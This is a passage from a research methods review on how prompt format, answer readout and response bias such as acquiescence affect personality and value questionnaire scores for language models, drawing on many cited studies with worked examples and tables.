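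This result is more directly relevant to trait scores than a distance for single items is. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the questions before taking the difference, so shifts in opposite directions cancelled, leaving a net shift toward one end of the list. The term $d(f)\,s(v)$ in the score equation represents this net shift.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reported that it hardly mattered for GPT-3.5 whether 1 or 7 stood for strong disagreement. This result from a single older model is weak evidence against the shift that Khan and colleagues found in all five of their models when they made a similar change.

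No general rule predicts whether a model will favour the first or last option. The nine models tested by Rupprecht and colleagues favoured the last, unlike the ChatGPT and Llama models in *SCOPE*. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that two Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizable preference favoured the last. Changing the labels could reverse a model's preference. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard correction and have to present the options in both orders.

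### Option labels

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results about labels. Schwager and colleagues found that labels were one of the two most influential parts of the prompt, but Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, found almost no effect. They gave open models 24 questions from the European Values Study in eight languages, using all 120 orders of the five options, letters or numbers as labels, and three prompt endings, for a total of 5,760 prompts per question. They then calculated how much knowing one feature of the prompt reduces uncertainty about whether the model's answer is agree, disagree or neutral. In the seven most consistent of more than thirty models, knowing the order of the options removed 0.21 to 0.26 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1.58, while knowing whether the labels were letters or numbers removed 0.01 to 0.02.

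The comparison somewhat favors order, which has 120 settings and so looks informative partly by chance. After an adjustment for this, order still scored about four to eight times as high as labels.

The design may also hide label effects. Suppose a model tends to choose the letter A but has no such tendency with the number 1. Across all 120 orders, A stands next to "strongly agree" as often as next to "strongly disagree", so the tendency favours no particular answer. In one fixed order, it would shift every answer toward the same end of the scale. The small figure that Labat and colleagues report is therefore compatible with strong label bias in an ordinary questionnaire. It suggests that balancing the order removes much of the bias from the answers.

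Other differences probably contribute. Schwager and colleagues included Roman numerals and the arbitrary labels x1 to x5, which may be harder for a model to use than letters or ordinary numbers. Their distance measure also includes changes in probability that don't alter the top answer, whereas Labat and colleagues counted only the top answer.

Labels and order also interact. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 1,235 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion-poll questions, with five reworded answer scales, six option orders and four ways of labeling the options. They used eight open-weight models from four families, including both base models and instruction-tuned ones, which are fine-tuned on examples of following instructions. The base models favored early options and reacted strongly to labels, and some reversed their position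 on the same question. Response variance was about half as large in the instruction-tuned models. When the options came in random order, these models were most consistent without labels. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to conflicts in linking each symbol to its answer.

Testing one part of a prompt at a time can miss interactions between parts. Huang reports that Brucks and Toubia (2025) tested combinations of order, labels and framing, found that prompt structure itself creates artifacts, and recommended combining answers from several structures.

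### The task instruction

The five instructions used by Schwager and colleagues differ in more than word choice. One presents the task as a psychological evaluation and has the model judge how much the statement "applies to you". Another gives an example statement about spending time with others and has the model rate how far it agrees. A third puts the statement before the answer options. All five are realistic and were adapted from published studies, so their large effect is a reason for caution when comparing results across papers. We can't tell from this result which of the differences matter.

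Smaller edits seem to change answers less. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared four versions of a system prompt that tells the model to be a consistent survey respondent. One version adds a request for "a coherent personality, logic, and set of values", and another is a single short sentence. The answers differed little between versions. They did change when the model was told to be an *inconsistent* respondent, so the system prompt did have an effect.

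Together, these results suggest that researchers should rewrite the instructions completely rather than swap a few words. Otherwise, a model could look stable only because the versions were nearly identical. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli noted in 2023 that scores on personality questionnaires are sensitive to variations in the prompt.

### Item wording

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, used a language model to write 100 paraphrases of each item in the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. Two of the researchers checked and improved the paraphrases. The team also shuffled the original items into 250 orders and measured how much the answer to each item varied. Except in a separate test of reasoning, they used the model's most probable output, so random sampling contributed little to the variation. Even models with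 more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 steps on the answer scale.

Paraphrasing made answers no more variable than shuffling did for 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but it added variability for the four larger models. Schwager and colleagues, who took their item versions from this collection, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Rewording was usually among the weakest influences in their study, but it affected Qwen3-14B more than the smaller Qwen models.

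Paraphrases can differ slightly in meaning, so a more capable model may be right to answer them differently. This makes sensitivity to paraphrases harder to interpret than sensitivity to labels, and the interpretation depends largely on how carefully someone has checked that the paraphrases match in meaning.

Findings on opinion questions are mixed. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models relatively consistent across paraphrases. In the experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, paraphrasing a whole question shifted most models' answers more than replacing five words with synonyms. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together shifted the answers of eight of the nine models more than any single alteration.

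Rewriting items to suit language models does not make the answers more stable either. When Tosato and colleagues did this, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much as with the original items.

### Separators and the chat template

Concern about separators comes mainly from tests with right and wrong answers. According to Tosato and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that switching between equivalent prompts, with differences such as extra spaces or different punctuation, could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum for task accuracy, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the shift in a personality score.

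For value questions, the closest evidence comes from Labat and colleagues, who added nothing, a space or a line break after the final "Answer:" in the prompt. This can matter because some models treat a space and the following letter as one token, so a space already in the prompt changes which tokens are likely to come next. The effect was small, between 0.008 and 0.032 bits. It was largest in Llama-3.1-70B, which was also the most consistent model overall. As with labels, using all 120 option orders may have hidden a push toward one end of the scale. They also varied only the end of the prompt, not the brackets, full stops or line breaks between options.

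Evidence on the chat template is weaker still. Schwager and colleagues mention a related change, moving the description of the person from the system prompt to the user's message, but did not test it. Even careful studies can have small differences of this sort between models. Huang used no system prompt except for the two Gemini models, which needed a one-line instruction to make their answers readable. Given Hugging Face's warning about wrong markers, forcing unfamiliar templates on a model is a poor way to sample formats. A safer check is to keep the model's own template and run a subset of items with and without its default system prompt, if it has one.

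### Changes that ask a different question

Some studies also change the number of options. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. It appeared to value some countries' people more than others when given four options and no neutral one, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a neutral fifth option was added. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that adding or removing a middle option changed the answers more than removing "Don't know" did. A respondent with no preference can say so only when there is a neutral option, so the two versions are not equivalent. The number of options should stay the same throughout a comparison.

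Khan and colleagues found that asking for only a number, rather than the full text of the option, was enough to significantly change the answers of all five models they tested. This changes the readout, and mixing readouts would make it hard to tell which part of the prompt had an effect.

The order of the items can also affect the answers, though it isn't part of any single item's format. Tosato and colleagues found that shuffling the items mattered only when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Keeping them there made the smaller models' answers much more variable and the four largest models' answers less variable. The large models' greater stability isn't necessarily an improvement, since they could be matching their earlier answers. Asking each item in a new conversation avoids the problem.

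### Newer and more capable models

Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including several released in 2026, on 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. The 23 test settings differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. In one part, the models rated each course of action in 24 equivalent forms that varied the numeric scale, the wording and the direction. The typical spread between forms was 0.14 on a range from −1 to 1, which is about 7% of the range, or 0.28 of a step on a five-point scale. This looks smaller than the differences in small open models, although the measures are not the same.

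Yes/no questions were far less reliable. Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first or last. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 toward "no", where −1 is the strongest possible. Most of this bias (−0.70) was toward the word "no" itself, and the rest (−0.21) was toward the option printed last.

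GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced both labels and order, the model still preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42. The nearest counterpart in a personality questionnaire is probably acquiescence, which changing the labels and order would not reveal. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases with maximum reasoning, but without reasoning, word, position and label all affected its answers. Neither release date nor size predicted which models did well.

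Studies of older and smaller models give more support to the idea that sensitivity falls with capability. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, and Tosato and colleagues found that answers to the same item varied less as model size increased. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Labat and colleagues tested, the share of prompts that produced a model's most common answer rose from 44% at 7 billion parameters to 59% at 72 billion. But when they grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, the 7-billion model was more consistent than the 32-billion one. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of political stances, found no clear advantage for larger models in most families, possibly because the models run locally were all too small.

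Tosato and colleagues found that larger models gave more extreme trait scores, and they point out that answers near 1 or 5 have less room to vary. This could also explain part of the apparent improvement. Very small models seem to be the most sensitive. For larger models, size or release date is not a good enough reason to skip the check, particularly since the same model can behave differently at different reasoning settings.

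### Choosing what to vary

Option order is the first format change to test when comparing fine-tuned variants, because reversing it takes little work, does not change the meaning and can reveal a bias in one direction. Labels and instructions come next. Varying these parts together is better than varying them one at a time, since their effects do not simply add up.

| Part | Size of effect | Models tested | Vary it? |
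|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | An answer moved from first to last place gained 5% to about 2,000% (Rupprecht and colleagues); average shifts often above a third of a step on four-option scales (Khan and colleagues) | Nine models from 1B parameters to Gemini 1.5 Pro; five large models of 2024–25 | Yes. Use each order and its reverse equally often |
| Option labels | One of the two strongest parts in a fixed order (Schwager and colleagues); very small once all orders are balanced (Labat and colleagues) | 13 open models up to 14B; seven open models, 7B to 72B | Yes. Use letters and ordinary numbers |
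| Task instruction | One of the two strongest parts with full rewrites (Schwager and colleagues); small with light edits (*LLMs as survey respondents*) | 13 open models up to 14B; a separate set of survey-answering models | Yes. Write several complete versions |
| Item wording | Usually weaker than instruction and labels (Schwager and colleagues); adds variability above 50B (Tosato and colleagues) | 13 open models up to 14B; 23 open models | Yes, if people have checked the paraphrases. Give every variant the same set |
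| Separators | 0.008 to 0.032 bits for the end of the prompt (Labat and colleagues); little evidence on other separators | Seven open models, 7B to 72B | Optional. Cheap to include |
| Chat template | No estimate from these experiments | None | Keep each model's own. Test the default system prompt on a subset |
| Number of options | A neutral option removed GPT-4o's apparent preferences between countries (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4o | No. Keep it fixed |
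| Sequence of items | Matters only if earlier answers stay in the conversation (Tosato and colleagues) | 23 open models | No. Ask each item in a new conversation |

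## Choosing how to read the model's answer

A readout is the method a researcher uses to extract an answer from the model. The same model can score differently on the same item under different readouts, and some apparent format sensitivity may come from the readout.

### Three readouts

To use option probabilities, the researcher takes the probability the model assigns to each option label instead of having it write a reply. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the labels' probabilities to add up to 1. The item score is either the most probable option or the average of the options, weighted by their probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this method suited early base models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret.

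The model can write a short text answer, which a program called a parser converts into an option. The researcher can ask for a single letter, or also block every token that isn't part of a valid option. Blocking guarantees a usable answer but hides refusals.

When the model answers after reasoning, it first writes a justification, and the parser takes the option at the end. The prompt can be almost the same as one that asks for the answer alone. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked models to rate how important family is in human life from 1 to 4. One prompt asked for only the number, and the other asked for a step-by-step justification and then the number. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, supports all three readouts.

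Different ways of reading the answer can give different results. For the item "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", with options from A for "very inaccurate" to E for "very accurate", a chat model might give a probability of 0.60 to the word "As", the start of "As an AI, I don't go to parties". It might give 0.04 each to A, B and E, 0.12 to C and 0.16 to D. Rescaling these five probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.1 each for A, B and E, 0.3 for C and 0.4 for D.

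| Readout | What the researcher gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities, weighted average | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 | 3.3 |
| Option probabilities, most probable option | D | 4 |
| Short text, careful parser | "As an AI, I don't go to parties, so C" | 3 |
| Short text, parser that takes the first capital letter from A to E | The "A" in "As" | 1 |
| Answer after reasoning | A paragraph about talking to many users but never at parties, ending in B | 2 |

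These numbers are invented, but a real model's answers can contradict each other just as much. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses a story in which a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy fears failing because maths is too hard. When Gemma 12B had to choose who is bad at maths, it picked "undetermined". When it had to rate the statement that the boy is bad at maths, it strongly disagreed. When it was given no options, it answered "The boy."

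### When the next token is not the answer

In the example, 60% of the probability fell outside the answer options, and rescaling hid this. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often first-token probabilities and text answers disagree. They asked six chat models 414 opinion-poll questions, with the options in ten different orders. The most probable option letter differed from the option chosen in the text 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explain many of these mismatches, since the 7B model refused up to half of the questions, but many others had different causes. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the 70B model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, but its text answers varied much more.

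Those models are old, and the problem can be negligible in newer work. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that valid answers to a Big Five questionnaire received a median total probability of 0.999 before rescaling. Recording this figure takes almost no effort. Researchers comparing fine-tuned variants need it for every variant, because training can change how often a model refuses or starts with a phrase like "Sure".

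Option probabilities also seem to change more with the format than text answers do. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Survey Response Generation*, which compares eight ways of obtaining answers across 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. They showed ten open models the answer options in full or with labels, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed across these four versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

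| Readout | Models with 7–8B parameters | Models with 32–70B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities, other tokens blocked | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Text restricted to valid options | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then restricted text | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies itself | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Schwager and colleagues used option probabilities, so the distances they found between formats may be larger than text answers would have shown. But the models in the table were predicting real people's answers from descriptions that often included their politics. A model has less to base a stable answer on when a personality item comes with no such description.

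### How much format sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. A model may give the right answer in unexpected words, and a rigid scoring rule then counts it as wrong. If the prompt affects the wording, accuracy appears to depend on the prompt even when the answer stays the same. Comparing option probabilities can cause a similar error, because the most probable option may differ from the model's written answer.

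The researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates per set. The templates differed in the instruction, the option labels and the way they asked for the answer. The usual scoring compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and applied fixed matching rules for two of the three open-ended sets. The researchers then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written response matched the correct answer.

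On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Stable scoring doesn't always require a language model as judge, since rules that recognized equivalent expressions were about as stable on maths problems.

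Human annotators largely agreed with the judge. Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because it stays the same when one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The argument against option probabilities seems to apply to questionnaires too, since Ahnert and colleagues found the same weakness when the questions had no correct answer. Rigid matching is less of a problem when the model replies with one letter, because a single letter is hard to misparse.

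A judge is also less useful for a questionnaire, because it can identify which option a reply means but has no correct answer to show when the format has changed the model's choice. Stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable trait scores. If a test's correct answers are spread evenly over A to D, a preference for A gains some points and loses others, so accuracy may change little. On a questionnaire where A always means "very inaccurate", the same preference pushes every answer toward disagreement. Hua and colleagues therefore give a good reason to choose the readout carefully, but their results don't show that doing so would remove format effects on trait scores.

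### Whether reasoning removes position bias

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with and without reasoning on MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. They ran the test once with every correct answer under A, once under B, once under C and once under D. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions for six of the models. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the gap combines position bias and label bias.

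| Model | Direct answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models. With direct answers, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a larger gap than the 8-billion one, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Adding five solved examples sometimes made the bias much worse, raising Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points with direct answers and GPT-5.2's to 8.1 points with reasoned ones. The gap also varied by language, and GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning before the answer.

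Reasoning before answering may help less on a personality questionnaire than on an exam. A model can work out the answer to an exam question and then only has to find the matching option, but it has no comparable way to derive whether it enjoys parties. In Ahnert and colleagues' political surveys, reasoning before a restricted answer did not improve agreement between formats. Reasoning did seem to help Claude Opus 5 with Huang's moral dilemmas, though.

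Reasoning may matter most on questions where the answer isn't clear. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five frontier models on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. Overall agreement between the models hardly changed, at 0.79 and 0.78. On 21 disputed scenarios, however, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10.

Step-by-step reasoning can also change the answers themselves. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that it raised models' average scores for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. If some fine-tuned variants reasoned before answering and others didn't, shifts like these could make scores on different values correlate. Variants could differ in this way by accident, since models often keep reasoning when told to answer directly. According to *Thinking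 Inertia* (2026), how often they do so depends on the kind of answer required. Researchers who want direct answers should check the raw output for reasoning.

### One answer or many samples

A model can write its answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, or by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Libovický tested both on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between each model's answers and the US averages.

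For Mistral 7B with reasoning, the measured distance from Americans was 0.188 under greedy decoding and 0.022 under sampling. The same measure gives 0.009 between the US and the UK and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The model therefore appears much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians under greedy decoding, but about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are under sampling. A greedy answer depends on a single line of reasoning, while sampling averages over many. The whole questionnaire also ran in one conversation, so an unusual early answer could have influenced later ones.

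Reasoning had no consistent effect. With sampling, it reduced Mistral's distance from the US averages from 0.041 to 0.022 but increased EuroLLM's from 0.059 to 0.125. Libovický recommends reasoning with at least 100 samples. For trait comparisons, sampling is easier to justify than reasoning, because closeness to human averages doesn't show that a readout measures a model's traits well.

Taking only the most probable option can also exaggerate small differences between variants. Suppose a model gives "moderately accurate" a probability of 0.51 and "neither inaccurate nor accurate" 0.49, and fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities. The most probable answer drops from 4 to 3, while the weighted average falls only from 3.51 to 3.49.

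Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė turned the same stored probabilities into survey answers in several ways and scored how closely the results resembled human data. The model Jev 1.13 would have ranked 27th among 47 text-generating models if its answers were weighted averages rounded to whole numbers, and 5th if they were the most probable options, although most of the gain came from the noisiest part of the score. They advise fixing and reporting the method before scoring, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can decide which properties of the data look good.

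### Readouts that change the task

Merzlyakova and colleagues also compared answer formats on 158 gender-related opinion questions. Of their three models, Mistral 7B came closest to the human answers when it chose from fixed options or wrote freely, but was furthest away when it rated its agreement with statements. Gemma 12B showed the opposite pattern. In a separate test of gender bias, Mistral was the most biased model with fixed options and the least biased in free text.

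The answer format also contributes to these reversals, because choosing one option means rejecting the others, while rating each statement separately allows agreement with several. The models also avoided taking a position more often in free text, which lowers measured bias without showing that the underlying bias is smaller. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that changing the answer format may change the decision the model has to make. A trait comparison should therefore use the same statement and answer options under both readouts.

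### A rule for comparing variants

Fine-tuning can change how much two readouts differ. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, used a 27-billion-parameter model and several fine-tuned variants to predict shopping behavior, for example whether customers would redeem a coupon. They took the probability of "yes" both immediately and after the model had written a short rationale, and measured how often each readout ranked a customer who redeemed the coupon above one who didn't. On one task, the immediate readout was 2.2 percentage points worse than the later one for the untuned model. On another task, it was 14.5 points better for a variant trained on invented customer personas. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, also found that the readout can change whether fine-tuning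 appears to have affected sensitivity.

Researchers should choose one main way to read the model's answers before seeing any scores, and use it for every variant. For chat models, a text answer restricted to the valid options is a reasonable default, and Ahnert and colleagues recommend this kind of method over token probabilities. Sampling several answers per format avoids relying on a single one. Running some items without the restriction will show whether the model tends to refuse under certain variants. Option probabilities are a good alternative if nearly all the probability falls on valid answers in every variant, because they give the whole distribution without repeated sampling. The reasoning setting, on or off, should be the same for every variant.

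The next step is to repeat a subset of items with a second readout and compare the differences between variants under the two readouts. Suppose a chat model scores 3.6 on agreeableness with short text answers and its fine-tuned variant scores 3.9, a difference of 0.3. With reasoning, the scores might be 3.2 and 3.5. Both are 0.4 lower, but the difference is still 0.3. If the fine-tuned variant had instead scored 3.2 with reasoning, the difference would have disappeared, and the researchers should report it as specific to short text answers. A drop in a model's score between readouts does not mean that the model has become less agreeable, because its parameters are the same.

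A difference that appears under both readouts can still come from response bias. Meyer and colleagues compared restricted text answers with option probabilities and found strong signs of response bias in both.

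## Testing whether model differences reflect response bias or traits

Comparing a model's answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items can reveal a response bias, which changing the readout does not. An extraverted model should agree with "Am the life of the party" and disagree with "Keep in the background". If it agrees with both, something other than extraversion is raising its answers. Meyer and colleagues used this comparison to estimate how much of the variation between models comes from traits and how much from response bias.

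### Splitting one model's answers into trait and bias

The first step is to average the model's answers to the forward-keyed items and, separately, its answers to the reverse-keyed items, without flipping either set. Once random noise has averaged out, a model with trait level θ and response bias b has these averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$\bar R_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar R_r = 6 - \theta + b$$

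Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

$$\hat\theta = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r) \qquad\qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - 3$$

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire with 300 items. Its Neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and 27 reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". Suppose a model averages 3.9 on the forward-keyed items and 3.3 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.3, so the trait is 0.3 above the scale midpoint of 3, at 3.3. Half the sum is 3.6, which is 0.6 above the midpoint, so the bias is +0.6.

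This model would get a neuroticism score of 3.9 from the forward-keyed items alone and 2.7 from the reverse-keyed items alone, after their scores are reversed. A researcher could therefore describe the same model as anxious or calm by choosing which items to use. The full scale gives 3.36, close to the trait estimate, because it has nearly equal numbers of both kinds of item.

The calculation removes a tendency to agree from the trait estimate, but it does not remove a tendency to choose the midpoint or the end points, which Meyer and colleagues acknowledge their equation leaves out.

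A model can also seem biased because it misreads the reverse-keyed items. If its trait is 4.2 and it misreads all of them, it averages 4.2 on both sets, so the formulas give it a bias of +1.2 even though it has no tendency to agree.

### What the correlation between the two averages means

With many models, the researcher can plot one average against the other. If three models have no bias and trait levels of 2, 3 and 4, their pairs of averages are (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2), which correlate at −1. If all three instead have a trait level of 3 and biases of −1, 0 and +1, the pairs are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), which correlate at +1.

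Real models differ in both respects. The covariance of the two averages is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; b - \theta) = \mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The constant 6 drops out because it is the same for every model, and the two cross-terms cancel even if bias and trait are related. A positive correlation therefore means that models differ more in bias than in the trait, and a negative correlation means that they differ more in the trait.

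If they are unrelated and there is little noise, each average has a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b). Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}(b)} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

### Results for models and people

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models, including 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models. They presented each item in a new conversation and restricted the open models to valid options. The human answers came from an existing data set of 20,993 people. The table shows the correlation between the forward and reverse averages for each trait.

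| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without those that never varied their answer | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% of the variation between models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, its share is 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people. Random noise would move both sets of figures toward 50%, so it can't explain the gap.

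Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations are lower but still clearly positive. Misread negations don't explain the result either. When Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items that contain no negation, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08.

These percentages describe how models differ from one another, not what makes up any one model's score. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.23 across a group of models and the trait has one of 0.10. Bias then accounts for 84% of the variation, although both spreads are small. If a developer trained variants to have very different personalities, with a trait standard deviation of 0.60, the same bias would account for only 13%. The figures from 56 general-purpose models don't apply to a set of fine-tuned variants, so anyone comparing variants has to recalculate the share.

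Other evidence also suggests that general-purpose models differ little in their Big Five scores. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families with items adapted for language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

### Size and access

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant.

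The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. This comparison favors the models, because random noise in one person's answers makes that person's bias look larger. When Meyer and colleagues averaged people's answers first, the proprietary models had more bias than the average person on every trait.

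The gap was wider on questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. Across the 14 personality and risk measures with enough items of both kinds, the mean size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. The profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed substantially with the choice of items.

### Why high internal consistency is weak evidence of a trait

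Researchers often defend a scale by showing that its items correlate with each other, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items. A shared response bias can produce these correlations even when no trait underlies them.

Reverse-keyed items lower the average correlation that response bias produces between items, because scoring flips the bias in their answers. Suppose models differ only in bias and a scale has four items. If all four are forward-keyed, every pair of items correlates at +1. If two are reverse-keyed, the two pairs with matching keys correlate at +1 and the other four pairs correlate at −1, so the average drops to −0.33.

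Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this dependence in 29 measures, comprising the five Big Five scales and 24 questionnaires and choice tasks on risk. The choice tasks varied whether the risky option was A or B, which serves the same purpose as reverse keying. In the models' answers, the average correlation between items fell steeply as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. The two figures correlated at −0.95 across the 29 measures, compared with only −0.41 in people's answers.

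On measures with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call reliable. On balanced measures, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one choice task. An alpha of 0.9 on a scale with only forward-keyed items therefore can't show that a set of models differs in the trait.

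The pattern appeared in all ten prompting conditions. The conditions differed in whether the model could see earlier items, whether the researchers used restricted text or option probabilities, and whether the options were in the usual or reverse order. Some also placed a real person's recorded answers before each item. The correlation between consistency and reverse keying ranged from −0.83 to −0.95. In every condition, it differed by no more than 0.09 between models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. The researchers tested the proprietary models only in the standard condition, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for those models when the prompt changes.

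### Agreement in earlier studies

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already found that models agree with opposite statements. They gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the results with answers from 1,015,342 people. Their measure of agreement bias is the forward average minus the flipped reverse average:

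$$\bar R_f - (6 - \bar R_r) = \bar R_f + \bar R_r - 6 = 2\hat b$$

The score is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula, so GPT-4's score of 0.6 corresponds to a bias of +0.3, and the other two models' scores of 1.5 correspond to +0.75. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but not conclusive.

All three models leaned toward agreement, but in the larger sample of 2026, some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. The term "agreement bias" is therefore too narrow to describe how current models differ, and a correction that assumes every model agrees too much would make some scores less accurate.

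Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in yes/no questions about legal texts. Five models first chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void". They then answered questions such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" On the English texts, all five models answered "yes" to the plain question less often than they had chosen the first option. Braun concluded that the models favor the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results for German and Polish texts showed no clear pattern.

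The answers to the "disagree" question don't support this conclusion well. GPT-4o had chosen the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 English texts. When asked whether it disagreed with that option, it should have answered "no" 2,129 times to be consistent, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an excess of "no" by comparing it with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the second option. The other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency requires.

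A preference for the first of two listed options could explain both results, since it would have inflated the first option's count in the original choice. The study also used questions with correct answers and no rating scale. Its results are a reason to be careful with yes/no formats, but they don't contradict the results from personality questionnaires.

### How this bias differs from format sensitivity

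The positive correlations in Meyer and colleagues' test show that models have different biases in the standard format, but they don't measure format sensitivity, which is how much each model's bias would change in another format.

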